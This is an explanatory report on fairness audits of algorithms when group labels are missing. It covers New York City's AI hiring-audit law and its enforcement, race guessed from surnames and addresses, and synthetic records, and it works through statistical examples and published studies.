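The researchers divided both limits by the highest group selection rate, which they left unchanged. The lower limit for the impact ratio was below 0.8 in 70% of cases. When they assumed that the unlabelled people were spread across groups in the same proportions as the labelled ones, the share fell to 28%.

The 70% figure shows how little many of these audits can rule out. It is not an estimate of how many tools discriminate, and Gerchick and colleagues think it unlikely that all the missing labels belong to one group. The formula also doesn't cover the full worst case, because it leaves out how unlabelled people could change the comparison group's rate. For the employer with 300 unlabelled people, it gives a range of 0.43 to 1.43, but the upper limit should be 1.72.

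Readers often couldn't tell whose decisions an audit described. About 75% of the reports used historical data, 16% used test data, and 9% were unclear. Reports on HireVue's hiring tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to share some of the same results. That may be legal, since the city allows pooling data, but an applicant to one of these companies can't find out how much of the data came from that company. In 62% of audits, the researchers couldn't tell which job the employer used the tool for.

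Some of the test data were worthless for detecting bias. One audit used randomly generated applicant scores, and another used data that gave every group the same selection rate. Random scores don't depend on the tool, so an audit that uses them would find near-parity however biased the tool was.

Even with complete labels, the scoring rate can miss disparities because employers choose their own cut-offs, which may be far from the median. Suppose a tool scores 100 people from each of two groups, and 50 from each are above the median. The impact ratio is 1, but if the employer interviews only the top 20, all of them could come from the same group. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring disparities across the whole range of scores.

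Under the city's definition, the impact ratio can't exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained a higher ratio. Most of these came from DCI Consulting Group, whose way of combining data sometimes led it to use a comparison group other than the most selected one.

### The audits that nobody can find

The published audits may also be more favourable than the unpublished ones. In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for up to half an hour each, as a determined job seeker might. The study found audit reports from 18 employers, including two reports that employers supplied later, and notices to candidates from 13. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell University's graduates, so it provides little evidence about low-paid work.

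The researchers can't say how many of the others broke the law, because a missing report doesn't establish whether an employer complied. They call this "null compliance". An employer without a report might not use an automated tool, might have decided its tool falls outside the definition, or might have an audit it prefers not to publish. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

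Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in these reports were below 0.8. This is consistent with the 53% in the later study, because that study counted audits with at least one low ratio, and each audit contains many ratios. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. One employer in the main study had removed a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although it may have stopped using the tool in the city.

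Withholding a bad result can make financial sense for an employer. Wright and colleagues calculate a maximum penalty of $547,500 a year for failing to comply, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. They can't prove that employers are hiding bad results, but the pattern is what one would expect if employers were doing so.

### Enforcement since 2023

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three-quarters of test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the department responsible. That department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found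 at least 17 possible violations in the same set.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the possible violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how employers published the results. Both work for DCI, which conducts these audits. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller found that the department could do so and rarely did.

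The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to review audits more thoroughly and to check whether employers renew them each year. It declined to study why it receives so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations, and said it relies on complaints because its resources are limited.

That constraint may have eased in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's note to clients from November, reports that the department has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, with a record of aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. The firm lists algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Stricter enforcement could lead to more published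 audits, but it wouldn't make them more informative about people without labels, because the rule requires only a count of those people.

### What an audit with missing labels should disclose

Tomar studies a different kind of audit, which compares several ways of making a model fairer and recommends one. The experiments use four prediction tasks built from US census survey data, including income and employment. For each task, the simulated auditor chooses among an ordinary model and four methods of reducing disparities by race and sex. Tomar then hides group labels from these methods and checks whether the recommendation changes. In seven settings, Tomar hides labels at random, leaving anywhere from 80% of them to none. In three others, Tomar hides far more labels for every other combination of race and sex than for the largest one.

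Hiding labels changed the recommendation in 37% of 22,400 comparisons, but the recommendations were unstable even with every label available. When Tomar kept all the labels and reran the audit with a different random seed, the number that controls its chance elements, the recommendation changed 54% of the time. The rate was higher only in the setting with no labels, where it reached 60%. In that setting, two of the methods had become identical to the ordinary model, and counting identical models once reduced the rate to 44%.

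These results don't show that missing labels are harmless to an audit. Tomar hid the labels only from the methods being compared and used the full set to measure the gaps, which a real auditor couldn't do. The reruns also drew different samples of people, so the 54% includes both sampling error and the methods' randomness, as Tomar acknowledges. The more useful finding is that a recommendation may be too unstable to rely on even with complete labels.

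A second experiment covers combinations of race and sex. One method sets a different cut-off for each group to make their error rates more equal. When it narrowed a gap by race or by sex, it worsened at least one measure for combinations of the two in 94% of cases, compared with 55% for reruns of the ordinary model. It also lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both for the whole population and for the worst-served combination, so it largely made the groups more equal by serving everyone worse. The simulated auditor would accept the loss of accuracy in only 1.7% of these cases. Among those, the method worsened at least one measure for the combinations 62% of the time, which is too close to 55% to rule out chance.

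From these cases, Tomar derives nine items that an audit report should contain:

| Purpose | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Show what the auditor compared | 1. Every method the auditor could have recommended<br>2. The rule for choosing between them, including how it breaks ties<br>3. Which methods made identical predictions |
| Put the results in context | 4. How often the same result changes between reruns with complete labels<br>5. How many people have labels and how many don't<br>6. Whether the labels are missing at random and, if not, who lacks them |
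| Show who bears the cost | 7. Gaps between combined groups, such as Black women and white men<br>8. Accuracy for the worst-served group, beside accuracy for everyone<br>9. Which group that is, and how often it changes between reruns |

Local Law 144 already requires parts of items 5, 7 and 8. Tomar says that the full list needs no demographic data beyond what an institution already holds, but item 4 calls for complete labels, which an auditor doesn't have when some are missing. The auditor can rerun the audit on only the labelled people, but they may differ from the rest. Item 6 is also hard to satisfy, because the auditor can't tell from the labelled records why the other labels are missing. The auditor can describe when and how the organisation asked people for their labels, which at least shows whether they already knew the decision when they answered.

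The list doesn't cover how the algorithm treated people without labels. Gerchick and colleagues recommend reporting this, and they also want auditors to publish the range of results that the missing labels allow. For the employer with 300 unlabelled people, that would mean adding that it selected 120 of them and that the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.44 to 1.72. The extra count would reveal very little about any individual, and a reader would no longer take 0.86 as evidence that the tool is fair.

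## When group labels are guessed from names and addresses

Auditors who have no record of race often guess it from people's surnames and addresses. These proxy labels are most common in US lending, where auditors often have nothing else to use. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) explains that Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally bars lenders from collecting an applicant's race for anything except a mortgage. A separate law requires mortgage lenders to collect it. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) notes that a lender may still invite applicants to state their race voluntarily, if it uses the answers only to check its own compliance.

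The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used proxy labels in its 2013 case against the car lender Ally Bank, which settled for $98 million. Republican staff of a House committee called the method "junk science", but insurance regulators have since proposed or allowed its use. A 2023 draft regulation in Colorado would require life insurers to guess applicants' race every year and test for gaps in approvals and premiums. New York State's 2024 guidance lets insurers rely on group labels "reasonably inferred using accepted statistical methodologies".

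### Combining a surname with a neighbourhood

The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It gives the probability that a person with surname s who lives in area g belongs to racial group r:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

The sum runs over all racial groups r′. P(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to group r, and P(g | r) is the share of group r that lives in area g. Both come from census tables.

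Suppose that 30% of people with a certain surname are Black and 70% are white, and that 4 in every 10,000 Black Americans live in a certain neighbourhood, compared with 1 in every 10,000 white Americans. For someone with that surname who lives there, the probability of being Black is (0.3 × 4) / (0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1), or 63%, up from 30% based on the surname alone. A variant called BIFSG, which Colorado's draft specifies, also multiplies each group's term by how common the person's first name is in that group.

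The formula is exact only if surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race. They are slightly related, because relatives often share a surname and live near each other. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, point out that broad racial categories also create a link. For example, an Asian American named Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern US. They still find the probabilities generally well calibrated, meaning that about 63% of the people given a 63% probability of being Black are Black.

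An auditor can then use the probabilities to give each person a hard label, which places them in one group, either the most likely one or one whose probability passes a threshold such as 80%. Alternatively, the auditor can use probability weights to split each person between groups, so this applicant would count as 0.63 of a Black applicant and 0.37 of a white one.

### How wrong labels shrink a gap

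Suppose an employer selects 50% of group A and 30% of group B. The auditor has only hard labels, and these are right for 95% of the people labelled A and 70% of those labelled B. Each labelled group is then a mixture:

- Labelled A: 0.95 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.49
- Labelled B: 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.36

The measured gap is 0.13 instead of 0.20. In general, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by the sum of the two accuracy rates minus 1, which is 0.65 here. A larger file doesn't help, because it contains the same mixture. The error can also change a verdict. If the employer selected 37.5% of group B, the true impact ratio would be 0.75, but the auditor would measure 0.84, which is above the warning level of 0.8.

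An auditor who knew both accuracy rates could divide 0.13 by 0.65 to recover the true gap. But this works only if the labelling errors are unrelated to the decisions, which is often untrue when labels are based on addresses. Members of group B whom the auditor mistakes for A would have to be selected at the same 30% rate as the rest of group B.

### When the neighbourhood drives the decision

Chen and colleagues give an example with two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. The rich one has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has the reverse. An auditor who knows only the addresses labels everyone in the rich neighbourhood A and everyone in the poor one B. If a lender approves everybody in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, it approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B, but the auditor measures 100% for A and 0% for B.

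The first two rows below are Chen and colleagues' examples, and the third is the second with the groups' approval rates swapped. Gaps are A minus B, in percentage points.

| Lending policy | Rich area, A / B approved | Poor area, A / B approved | True gap | Hard labels | Probability weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the neighbourhood matters | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| B does better than its neighbours | 70% / 80% | 20% / 30% | 10 | 46 | 18 |
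| A does better than its neighbours | 80% / 70% | 30% / 20% | 30 | 54 | 22 |

Hard labels overstate the gap in all three cases, because they credit group A with every approval in the rich area. Weights are exact when neighbours of different races get the same treatment. Otherwise, as the number of applicants grows, the error in a group's weighted rate approaches:

−(average covariance between group membership and approval among people with the same proxy information) / (the group's share of applicants)

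In the third row, members of A are more likely to be approved than their neighbours, so the covariance for A is positive and the weights understate A's rate. They overstate B's for the same reason. Weights therefore tend to hide the disparity auditors most want to find, where people who match on everything the proxy measures are treated differently by race.

Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 whose applicants had reported their race. The public file contains no surnames, so they guessed race from the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract alone. Hard labels overstated the approval gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 made this worse and increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%. Weights understated the same gaps, because most applicants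 lived in tracts where lenders approved white applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. The direction of the error is easier to predict with weights than with hard labels.

Weighted rates should be right on average if the auditor's model of race uses every input that the algorithm uses, because two people with the same inputs get the same decision whatever their race. But the auditor would need race probabilities for each combination of income, credit history and every other input, which census tables don't provide.

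### Insurance prices in North Carolina

Xin and colleagues tested BIFSG labels on 1,851,858 North Carolina voters, whose registration records state their race. They gave each voter the average monthly car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. Of the people labelled white, 86% were white, and of those labelled Black, 74% were Black. This is how much more each group paid per month than white voters:

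| Group | By self-reported race | Expected from mixing alone | By proxy label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Other | $2.53 | $1.33 | $2.93 |

The middle column shows only the first of two distortions, the mixing of groups. About 22% of the people labelled Black were white, which lowers the Black group's average premium, and 11% of those labelled white were Black, which raises the white group's average. These errors, together with smaller ones among the remaining groups, would cut the gap between Black and white voters from $2.66 to $1.71.

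The measured gap was nevertheless $3.42, because the errors also followed a geographical pattern. BIFSG tended to assign too many people to a race in places where that race was unusually common, and its errors were related to local prices even after the researchers allowed for racial make-up, income, poverty and unemployment. For Black voters, this second distortion outweighed the first. Adjusting the premiums for age, sex and local economic conditions didn't remove the distortion, as the gap was then $2.27 by proxy label and $1.74 by self-reported race.

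These results probably exaggerate how often proxies inflate a gap. The premiums vary only by ZIP code, age and sex, so they depend heavily on neighbourhood by construction, as in Chen and colleagues' first example. The pattern might differ for an insurer whose prices also depended on each driver's own record. Xin and colleagues also prove that mixing must reduce the differences between groups if as many Black people are labelled white as white people are labelled Black. They describe these errors in their data as comparatively balanced, but the counts are 140,072 and 82,036. The proof therefore doesn't strictly cover this case, although the middle column shows the shrinkage directly.

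### Why the data often fix only a range

In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) argue that any single estimate from proxies is misleading unless the auditor adds a strong assumption. A lender's file links names and addresses to decisions, and the census links them to race, but no file links race to decisions.

Suppose 100 applicants share a surname and a neighbourhood. Census data imply that 60 of them belong to group B, and the lender approved 50 of the 100. The share who are both in group B and approved can be anything within these limits:

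max(0, P(B) + P(approved) − 1) ≤ P(B and approved) ≤ min(P(B), P(approved))

The lender therefore approved between 10 and 50 people in group B. At one extreme, it approved 17% of group B and everyone in group A. At the other, it approved 83% of group B and nobody in group A. As with missing labels, more data of the same kind won't narrow this range. It narrows only if the proxy nearly determines either a person's group or the lender's decision. For example, if 95 of the 100 applicants belonged to group B, the group's approval rate would be between 47% and 53%.

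Kallus and colleagues calculated such ranges for 14,903 mortgage applications, using county, income or both as proxies. Every range contained the true gap, but all were wide and included zero, so an auditor could not have told which group was worse off. The data again lacked surnames, which would probably have narrowed the ranges. The researchers got much narrower ranges when they audited a formula for dosing the blood thinner warfarin, because the patients' genetic data predicted race very well.

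### Using surnames to correct the estimate

McCartan and colleagues propose an assumption that does give a single answer: among people of the same race in the same area, surname has no bearing on the outcome. Take two surnames in one neighbourhood, each with 100 job applicants. People with the first surname are 90% group B, and the employer selects 32 of them. People with the second are 20% group B, and it selects 46. If a and b are the selection rates for groups A and B, then:

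- 0.1a + 0.9b = 0.32
- 0.8a + 0.2b = 0.46

The solution is a = 0.50 and b = 0.30, a gap of 20 points. Probability weights would give 44% and 35%, a gap of 9 points, about half the true gap.

The researchers' method, BIRDiE, does this with thousands of surnames and a statistical model that keeps every rate between 0 and 1. They tested it on North Carolina voters. The actual gap between the shares of Black and white voters registered as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points. The estimated gap was 24.1 points using weights and 48.5 points using BIRDiE.

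BIRDiE assumes that within the same area, white voters named Smith and white voters named Thomas are equally likely to be Democrats. Weights assume this of Black and white voters named Smith, which is much harder to believe. *ℓBISG* (2026), which presents a version of BISG that uses lists of names typical of each group, also calls BIRDiE's assumption more credible in many cases.

But the surname assumption fails if the decision-maker reacts to names, as Airbnb hosts did in the experiment with invented guests. It is more plausible for an algorithm that never sees names than for a recruiter who reads them. It can also fail within a broad category such as "Asian", because surnames reveal national origin and outcomes may differ by origin. Neighbourhood can also cause problems, and for those cases *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*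 (2025) suggests a surname-only version of BISG, which gives more variable estimates but remains accurate in large samples.

### What hard labels do to a confidence interval

An auditor can also put the probabilities straight into a regression, which estimates how the outcome changes as the probability of belonging to a group rises. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (Kurbucz, 2026) compares this method with first replacing the probabilities with hard labels, which assign each person to the most likely group. In simulations with 8,000 people and four groups, 95% confidence intervals based on the probabilities contained the true value 95% of the time. Hard labels moved the estimate away from the true value and made the intervals 39% narrower, so the result looked more precise even though the intervals contained the true value only 1% of the time.

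Kurbucz also compared the two approaches on 464,700 voters in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, using surnames alone to predict race. The outcome was the number of November general elections in which each person voted from 2016 to 2024. These are the gaps from white voters in the same precinct, in standard deviations:

| Group | Self-reported race | Surname probabilities | Hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|
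| Black | −0.076 | −0.011 | −0.040 |
| Hispanic | −0.551 | −0.520 | −0.454 |
| Asian | −0.525 | −0.524 | −0.428 |

Using probabilities gave closer estimates of the two large gaps but a worse estimate of the small one, which nearly disappeared. Estimates based on probabilities can also be far off when the proxy directly affects the outcome. In a test on census income data, Kurbucz predicted race from details such as occupation, which affects income. For one combination of racial groups, the estimated gap was more than seven times the true one.

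### Whether a flawed estimate is better than none

The best case for proxies comes from research on tax audits. The US Internal Revenue Service doesn't record taxpayers' race or use it to choose whom to audit, but *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the agency audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The estimate is a range because the researchers couldn't observe race either. According to Procedurally Taxing's *Racial Disparities in IRS Audits*, the 2023 version of the study put the difference in audit rates at 0.81 to 1.24 percentage points.

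The range is wide, but even its lower end is a large disparity, so the uncertainty doesn't affect the main conclusion. The University of Chicago Law School's *Research From Jacob Goldin, Arun Ramesh, Colleagues Fuels Push to Fix Racial Disparities* reports that Democratic lawmakers and academics used the study to press the agency to spend some of its new funds on the problem. Nobody would have had this evidence if the researchers had insisted on real labels.

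The argument is weaker when the gap is small or when a lot depends on its exact size. Xin and colleagues warn that proxies can hide a real disparity or suggest a false one, and they recommend treating the results as a diagnostic tool. That seems right for Colorado's draft test, where a large enough, statistically significant gap leads to a closer look at the insurer's data. It would be risky to clear an insurer because the test found no such gap, or to base a fine on a single estimate.

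A small sample of real labels would make proxies much more trustworthy, because an auditor could use it to measure how often the guesses are right and whether the errors are related to the decisions. Where the law permits, an organisation could ask a random sample of people for their race, or a trusted third party could hold the answers and run the comparison.

### The privacy cost of guessing

Guessing someone's race creates a sensitive record about a person who may have chosen not to disclose it. The guess may also be wrong, as it was for 26% of the people labelled Black in Xin and colleagues' data, and people who don't know about it can't correct it. BIRDiE can refine the guess by taking the decision into account. For example, if an employer selects 50% of white applicants and 30% of Black ones, and rejects the applicant whom BISG gave a 63% probability of being Black, the updated probability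 is 71%.

The auditor doesn't need to see names and addresses. Because the census tables are public, the data holder can calculate the probabilities itself and share only weighted totals for each group. A regression needs more detail than these totals. An unusual set of probabilities can point to a rare surname, especially if the neighbourhood is also shared, but rounding the probabilities to protect privacy distorts the results. In Kurbucz's simulations, rounding to the nearest 0.2 shrank the estimated gaps by roughly 11% to 18% and reduced the intervals' coverage from 95% to 91%. If another organisation holds real labels, encrypted matching may make guessing unnecessary.

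## Synthetic records

An organisation that doesn't want to share real rows can share synthetic ones instead. The file looks like the original, with one row per person and the same columns, but a model generates its rows, which are not meant to describe real people. An auditor can regroup the rows, submit them to an algorithm or calculate any metric. The results depend on which patterns the model copied. In the simulations by Zaccour and colleagues, all four models understated every gap.

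### How a generator works

Most practical generators of differentially private tables follow a method often called select, measure, generate, which Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, explain in detail:

1. Select: the program or an expert chooses a set of small tables to preserve. These usually include one table for each column and some for pairs of columns, such as the number of women and men in each district.
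2. Measure: the program counts the real records in each cell of these tables and adds random noise to every count.
3. Generate: the program fits a model that agrees with the noisy tables as closely as possible, and draws artificial people from it.

Some generators go through the cycle many times, each time adding the table that the current model reproduces worst.

The last step uses only the noisy tables, so a pattern missing from them may not survive. The generator can't preserve every pattern, because each extra table uses up privacy budget and makes the model harder to fit. A file with 15 columns has 105 pairs of columns and 455 sets of three.

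One common way to choose is to calculate each pair's mutual information, which measures how much knowing one column helps predict the other and is zero if they are unrelated. The program then keeps the strongest pairs that link all the columns without forming a loop. With 15 columns, it keeps 14 of the 105 pairs.

### How a gap gets lost

Suppose the employer in the first hiring example also records whether each applicant has a degree:

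| | Group A invited | Group B invited | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a degree | 225 of 360 (62.5%) | 99 of 180 (55%) | 324 of 540 (60%) |
| Without a degree | 75 of 240 (31%) | 53 of 220 (24%) | 128 of 460 (28%) |
| All applicants | 300 of 600 (50%) | 152 of 400 (38%) | 452 of 1,000 (45%) |

The three columns form three pairs, and the rule keeps two. The link between group and invitation is the weakest, so the generator preserves only the tables of group by degree and degree by invitation. The fitted model therefore assumes that group makes no difference to invitations among people with the same degree status. It generates invitations for 60% of synthetic graduates and 28% of other synthetic people, regardless of group.

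Group A has more graduates (60%, against 45% in group B), so 47.1% of the artificial people in group A get an invitation, against 42.3% in group B. The gap has shrunk from −12 points to −4.8, and the impact ratio has risen from 0.76 to 0.90, even though the generator copied both of its chosen tables perfectly and added no noise. The remaining gap is the 15-point difference in the share of graduates multiplied by the 32-point difference that a degree makes to the invitation rate. If the groups had equal shares of graduates, the synthetic data would show no gap. The data omit the difference in how the employer treated people with the same education, which is what an auditor most needs to see.

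This loss barely affects the usual measure of a synthetic file's quality, the total variation distance averaged over all pairs of columns. The distance between two tables is half the sum of the absolute differences between their cells, with each cell expressed as a share of its table's total. It runs from 0 for identical tables to 1 for tables with nothing in common. Here it is only 0.034 for the table of groups by invitation, which would add 0.0003 to the average over the 105 pairs in a 15-column file.

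The missing link is a problem in practice. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families*, examined the tables that private generators of this kind chose for a well-known file of US census income data. The generator did not directly link a protected characteristic to income in any of 15 matched comparisons.

### Yuan and Wang's favourable verdict

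The main argument for auditing with synthetic records comes from *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, by Chih-Cheng Rex Yuan and Bow-Yaw Wang. They propose that an auditor who receives real records should make a synthetic copy and delete the originals so that hackers can't steal them. The auditor can then test any future model on the copy.

Yuan and Wang tried this with three models that predict income from the census file, one that predicts reoffending from the COMPAS data and one that predicts hospital readmission. They used the strongest-pairs rule with ε = 1, made 100 synthetic files from each dataset and averaged the results. These are the gaps between women and men for two of the models:

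| Gap in | Income, real | Income, synthetic | Reoffending, real | Reoffending, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of positive predictions | 0.193 | 0.011 | 0.131 | 0.081 |
| Accuracy | 0.025 | 0.017 | 0.008 | 0.015 |
| False positive rate | 0.018 | 0.006 | 0.025 | 0.080 |
| True positive rate | 0.011 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.083 |
| Share of positive predictions that are right | 0.194 | 0.032 | 0.171 | 0.055 |
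| Share of negative predictions that are right | 0.110 | 0.030 | 0.170 | 0.026 |

The average difference between the real and synthetic figures is 0.078 for the income model and 0.073 for the reoffending model. It is below 0.1 for all five models, and Yuan and Wang conclude that synthetic data generally preserve fairness properties with reasonable accuracy.

The first row contradicts that conclusion. The income model, a random forest, predicts a high income much more often for men than for women, and 94% of that gap disappears in the synthetic data. The average doesn't show this because three of the six real gaps were almost zero, so the synthetic figures for them were almost bound to be close. An auditor who looked at no data and reported zero for all six metrics would have been wrong by 0.092 on average, which also meets the 0.1 standard. Reporting all zeros would meet the standard for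 four of the five models.

The generator came close to producing that empty report. Across the three income models, the real gaps ranged from 0.002 to 0.346, but none of the 18 synthetic gaps was above 0.032. For this income model, the biggest error is in the rate of positive predictions, although Yuan and Wang attribute the largest errors to the last two metrics in the table, which are harder to reproduce because the model's prediction enters the calculation twice.

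The reoffending model shows a different failure. The gaps in both error rates are about 0.08 in the synthetic data but about 0.02 in the real data, so an auditor could raise a false alarm. The synthetic gaps in positive predictions, false positives and true positives are also nearly identical, as one would expect if the artificial people's outcomes were almost unrelated to the model's predictions, because the model would then flag the same share of reoffenders as of everyone else. The generator had probably lost most of the links between the outcome and the other columns. Yuan and Wang publish the gaps without a plus or minus sign, so readers can't tell whether any file would point an auditor to the wrong group.

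Yuan and Wang also report that the records become more accurate if the auditor tells the generator to preserve the link between group and outcome, though they give no figures. This finding fits the hiring example, and preserving the link should be standard practice. Yuan and Wang left this step out of their main tests to keep the method general, but every auditor of group disparities knows in advance that the link matters. The competition-winning software they used originally included a hand-picked table of sex, city and income for the same reason.

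Preserving that link may not be enough if the auditor has to run a model on the synthetic records. The model's decisions depend on all its inputs, so the generator also has to copy how those inputs differ between the groups. An organisation auditing a system already in use can avoid this requirement by adding the system's real decisions as a column before fitting the generator.

### Why small groups get the worst copies

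Noise distorts small counts most, but small groups fare badly even without it. Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, fitted generators to US census survey data with nearly 490,000 records and about ten times as many white people as Black people. They then compared the real and artificial tables for every pair of columns within each group. These are the average total variation distances, multiplied by 100:

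| Generator | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, ε = 1 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| AIM, no noise | 3.2 | 3.5 | 12.0 | 11.2 |
| MST, ε = 1 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 16.3 | 16.6 |
| MST, no noise | 7.6 | 6.9 | 16.0 | 16.4 |
| MST, ε = 1, separate model for each group | 5.6 | 7.5 | 16.4 | 15.4 |
| MST, no noise, separate model for each group | 4.8 | 5.0 | 6.9 | 6.3 |

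MST uses the strongest-pairs rule, while AIM adds tables one at a time and can include sets of three columns. The researchers adapted the versions without noise themselves, so these differ from the originals in other ways too. In the first four rows, errors for Black people are two to four times those for white people.

A generator that looks for the strongest patterns in the whole population will mostly find those of the majority. If two columns are closely related only among a tenth of the people, the table relating them looks unimportant, so the generator leaves it out. Andrey and colleagues confirmed in tests on invented data that a group also gets worse records when its patterns are too complicated for the generator, even if it is as large as the other group. A small group with complicated patterns has both disadvantages.

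Fitting a separate model to each group reduces the problem. Each person belongs to only one group, so each model can use the full privacy budget, except for the 1% that the researchers use to count the groups. Separate models also keep the link between group and decision, because they count the decisions within each group. Without noise, separate models cut MST's error for Black men from 16.0 to 6.9. At ε = 1 they didn't reduce it, because a small group's model is then fitted only to that group's noisy counts.

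Neural networks are the other main kind of generator. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network produces records while another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. A diffusion model turns random noise into records in many small steps. Neither requires anyone to choose tables, but Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) warn in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* that a GAN can drop small groups while its overall quality scores remain high. They add that diffusion models are not guaranteed to cover these groups either, so someone has to check each group.

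Nagesh, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Memisis*, report that a diffusion model preserved a disparity between combined groups. Their data concern psychiatric patients with a diagnosis of either schizophrenia or a mood disorder. They fitted six generators to 1,000 real records, drew 500 artificial ones from each and compared false positive rates, meaning how often patients in each group were misdiagnosed. In this table, the rate for white men is 1:

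| | Real data | Diffusion model | CTGAN | PATE-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 5.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.65 |
| Black women | 1.4 | 0.68 | 1.8 | 0.66 |
| Hispanic women | 2.0 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| White women | 0.69 | 0.07 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

The diffusion model preserves the direction of the largest disparity, which affects Black men, but makes it much smaller. It reverses the finding for Black and Hispanic women. Yet the diffusion records matched the real data in overall accuracy, at 94%. Nagesh and colleagues write that the rate stayed higher for Black men than for white men with every generator, but their own figure for PATE-GAN is 0.65. Each group has so few patients that chance could account for many of these changes, which is a reason not to rely on such a small file.

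### Disparities that a publisher removes on purpose

The publisher can also take a disparity out deliberately. Golob and colleagues study this as a way to give people fairer data for training models. They applied it to ten generators in 2,640 runs on the census income and COMPAS data. The strongest version cuts every path inside the generator that leads from a protected characteristic to the outcome. To measure the effect, they trained a classifier on the artificial records and compared its rates of positive predictions for groups of real people. These are the results for the income data:

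| Type of generator | Gap without the cut | Gap with the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Select, measure, generate | 0.210 | 0.103 |
| GAN | 0.164 | 0.018 |
| Diffusion | 0.159 | 0.025 |
| TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables | 0.200 | 0.056 |

The cut changed the average total variation distance for pairs of columns by only 0.003 across all the generators and both datasets. An audited organisation could therefore publish records with much of a disparity missing, and an auditor who checked only this score wouldn't notice.

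These gaps come from new classifiers rather than an existing algorithm under audit, so they don't show exactly how far the cut would move an audit's result. The cut also made outcomes harder to predict. In a related test, Golob and colleagues scrambled the outcomes at random until a classifier had lost the same amount of accuracy. For TabPFN, the scrambling alone closed 98% as much of the gap as the cut did. A loss of accuracy would therefore be a better warning sign than the similarity score, but an outsider can't detect it without real records to compare with.

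Even an honest publisher's choice of generator affects the result. Without any cut, the average gap in the COMPAS tests ranged from 0.22 for diffusion models to 0.34 for TabPFN. One private GAN gave every synthetic record the same outcome in 168 of 360 runs.

### Filling in small groups and missing columns

Some researchers use synthetic records to fill gaps in real data. In *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2025) examined how well hospital models that predict deaths and long stays work for narrow groups, such as Black women over 70. They used two collections of intensive care records, with 113,380 and 38,129 patients, and divided the patients into 32 groups by age, sex and ethnicity.

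For each group, the researchers set aside 80% of the relevant real records as the correct answer, then compared two substitutes, the remaining 20% and a large set of artificial patients. They measured AUROC, which shows how well a model ranks patients who die above those who survive, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking. Artificial patients from their best generator came closer to the correct answer than the small real sample did in 72% to 84% of groups. For deaths, the average error fell from 0.075 to 0.050 in the larger collection and from 0.142 to 0.081 in the smaller one.

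The comparison favours the artificial patients over the small real sample, because the researchers had fitted the generator to the same records that served as the correct answer. A hospital with enough patients to fit the generator could instead test its model on all of them. The study suggests that a good generator can pass on some of what a hospital knows about a small group to an outsider who can't see the records, but it doesn't show that generating more patients creates new information about the group.

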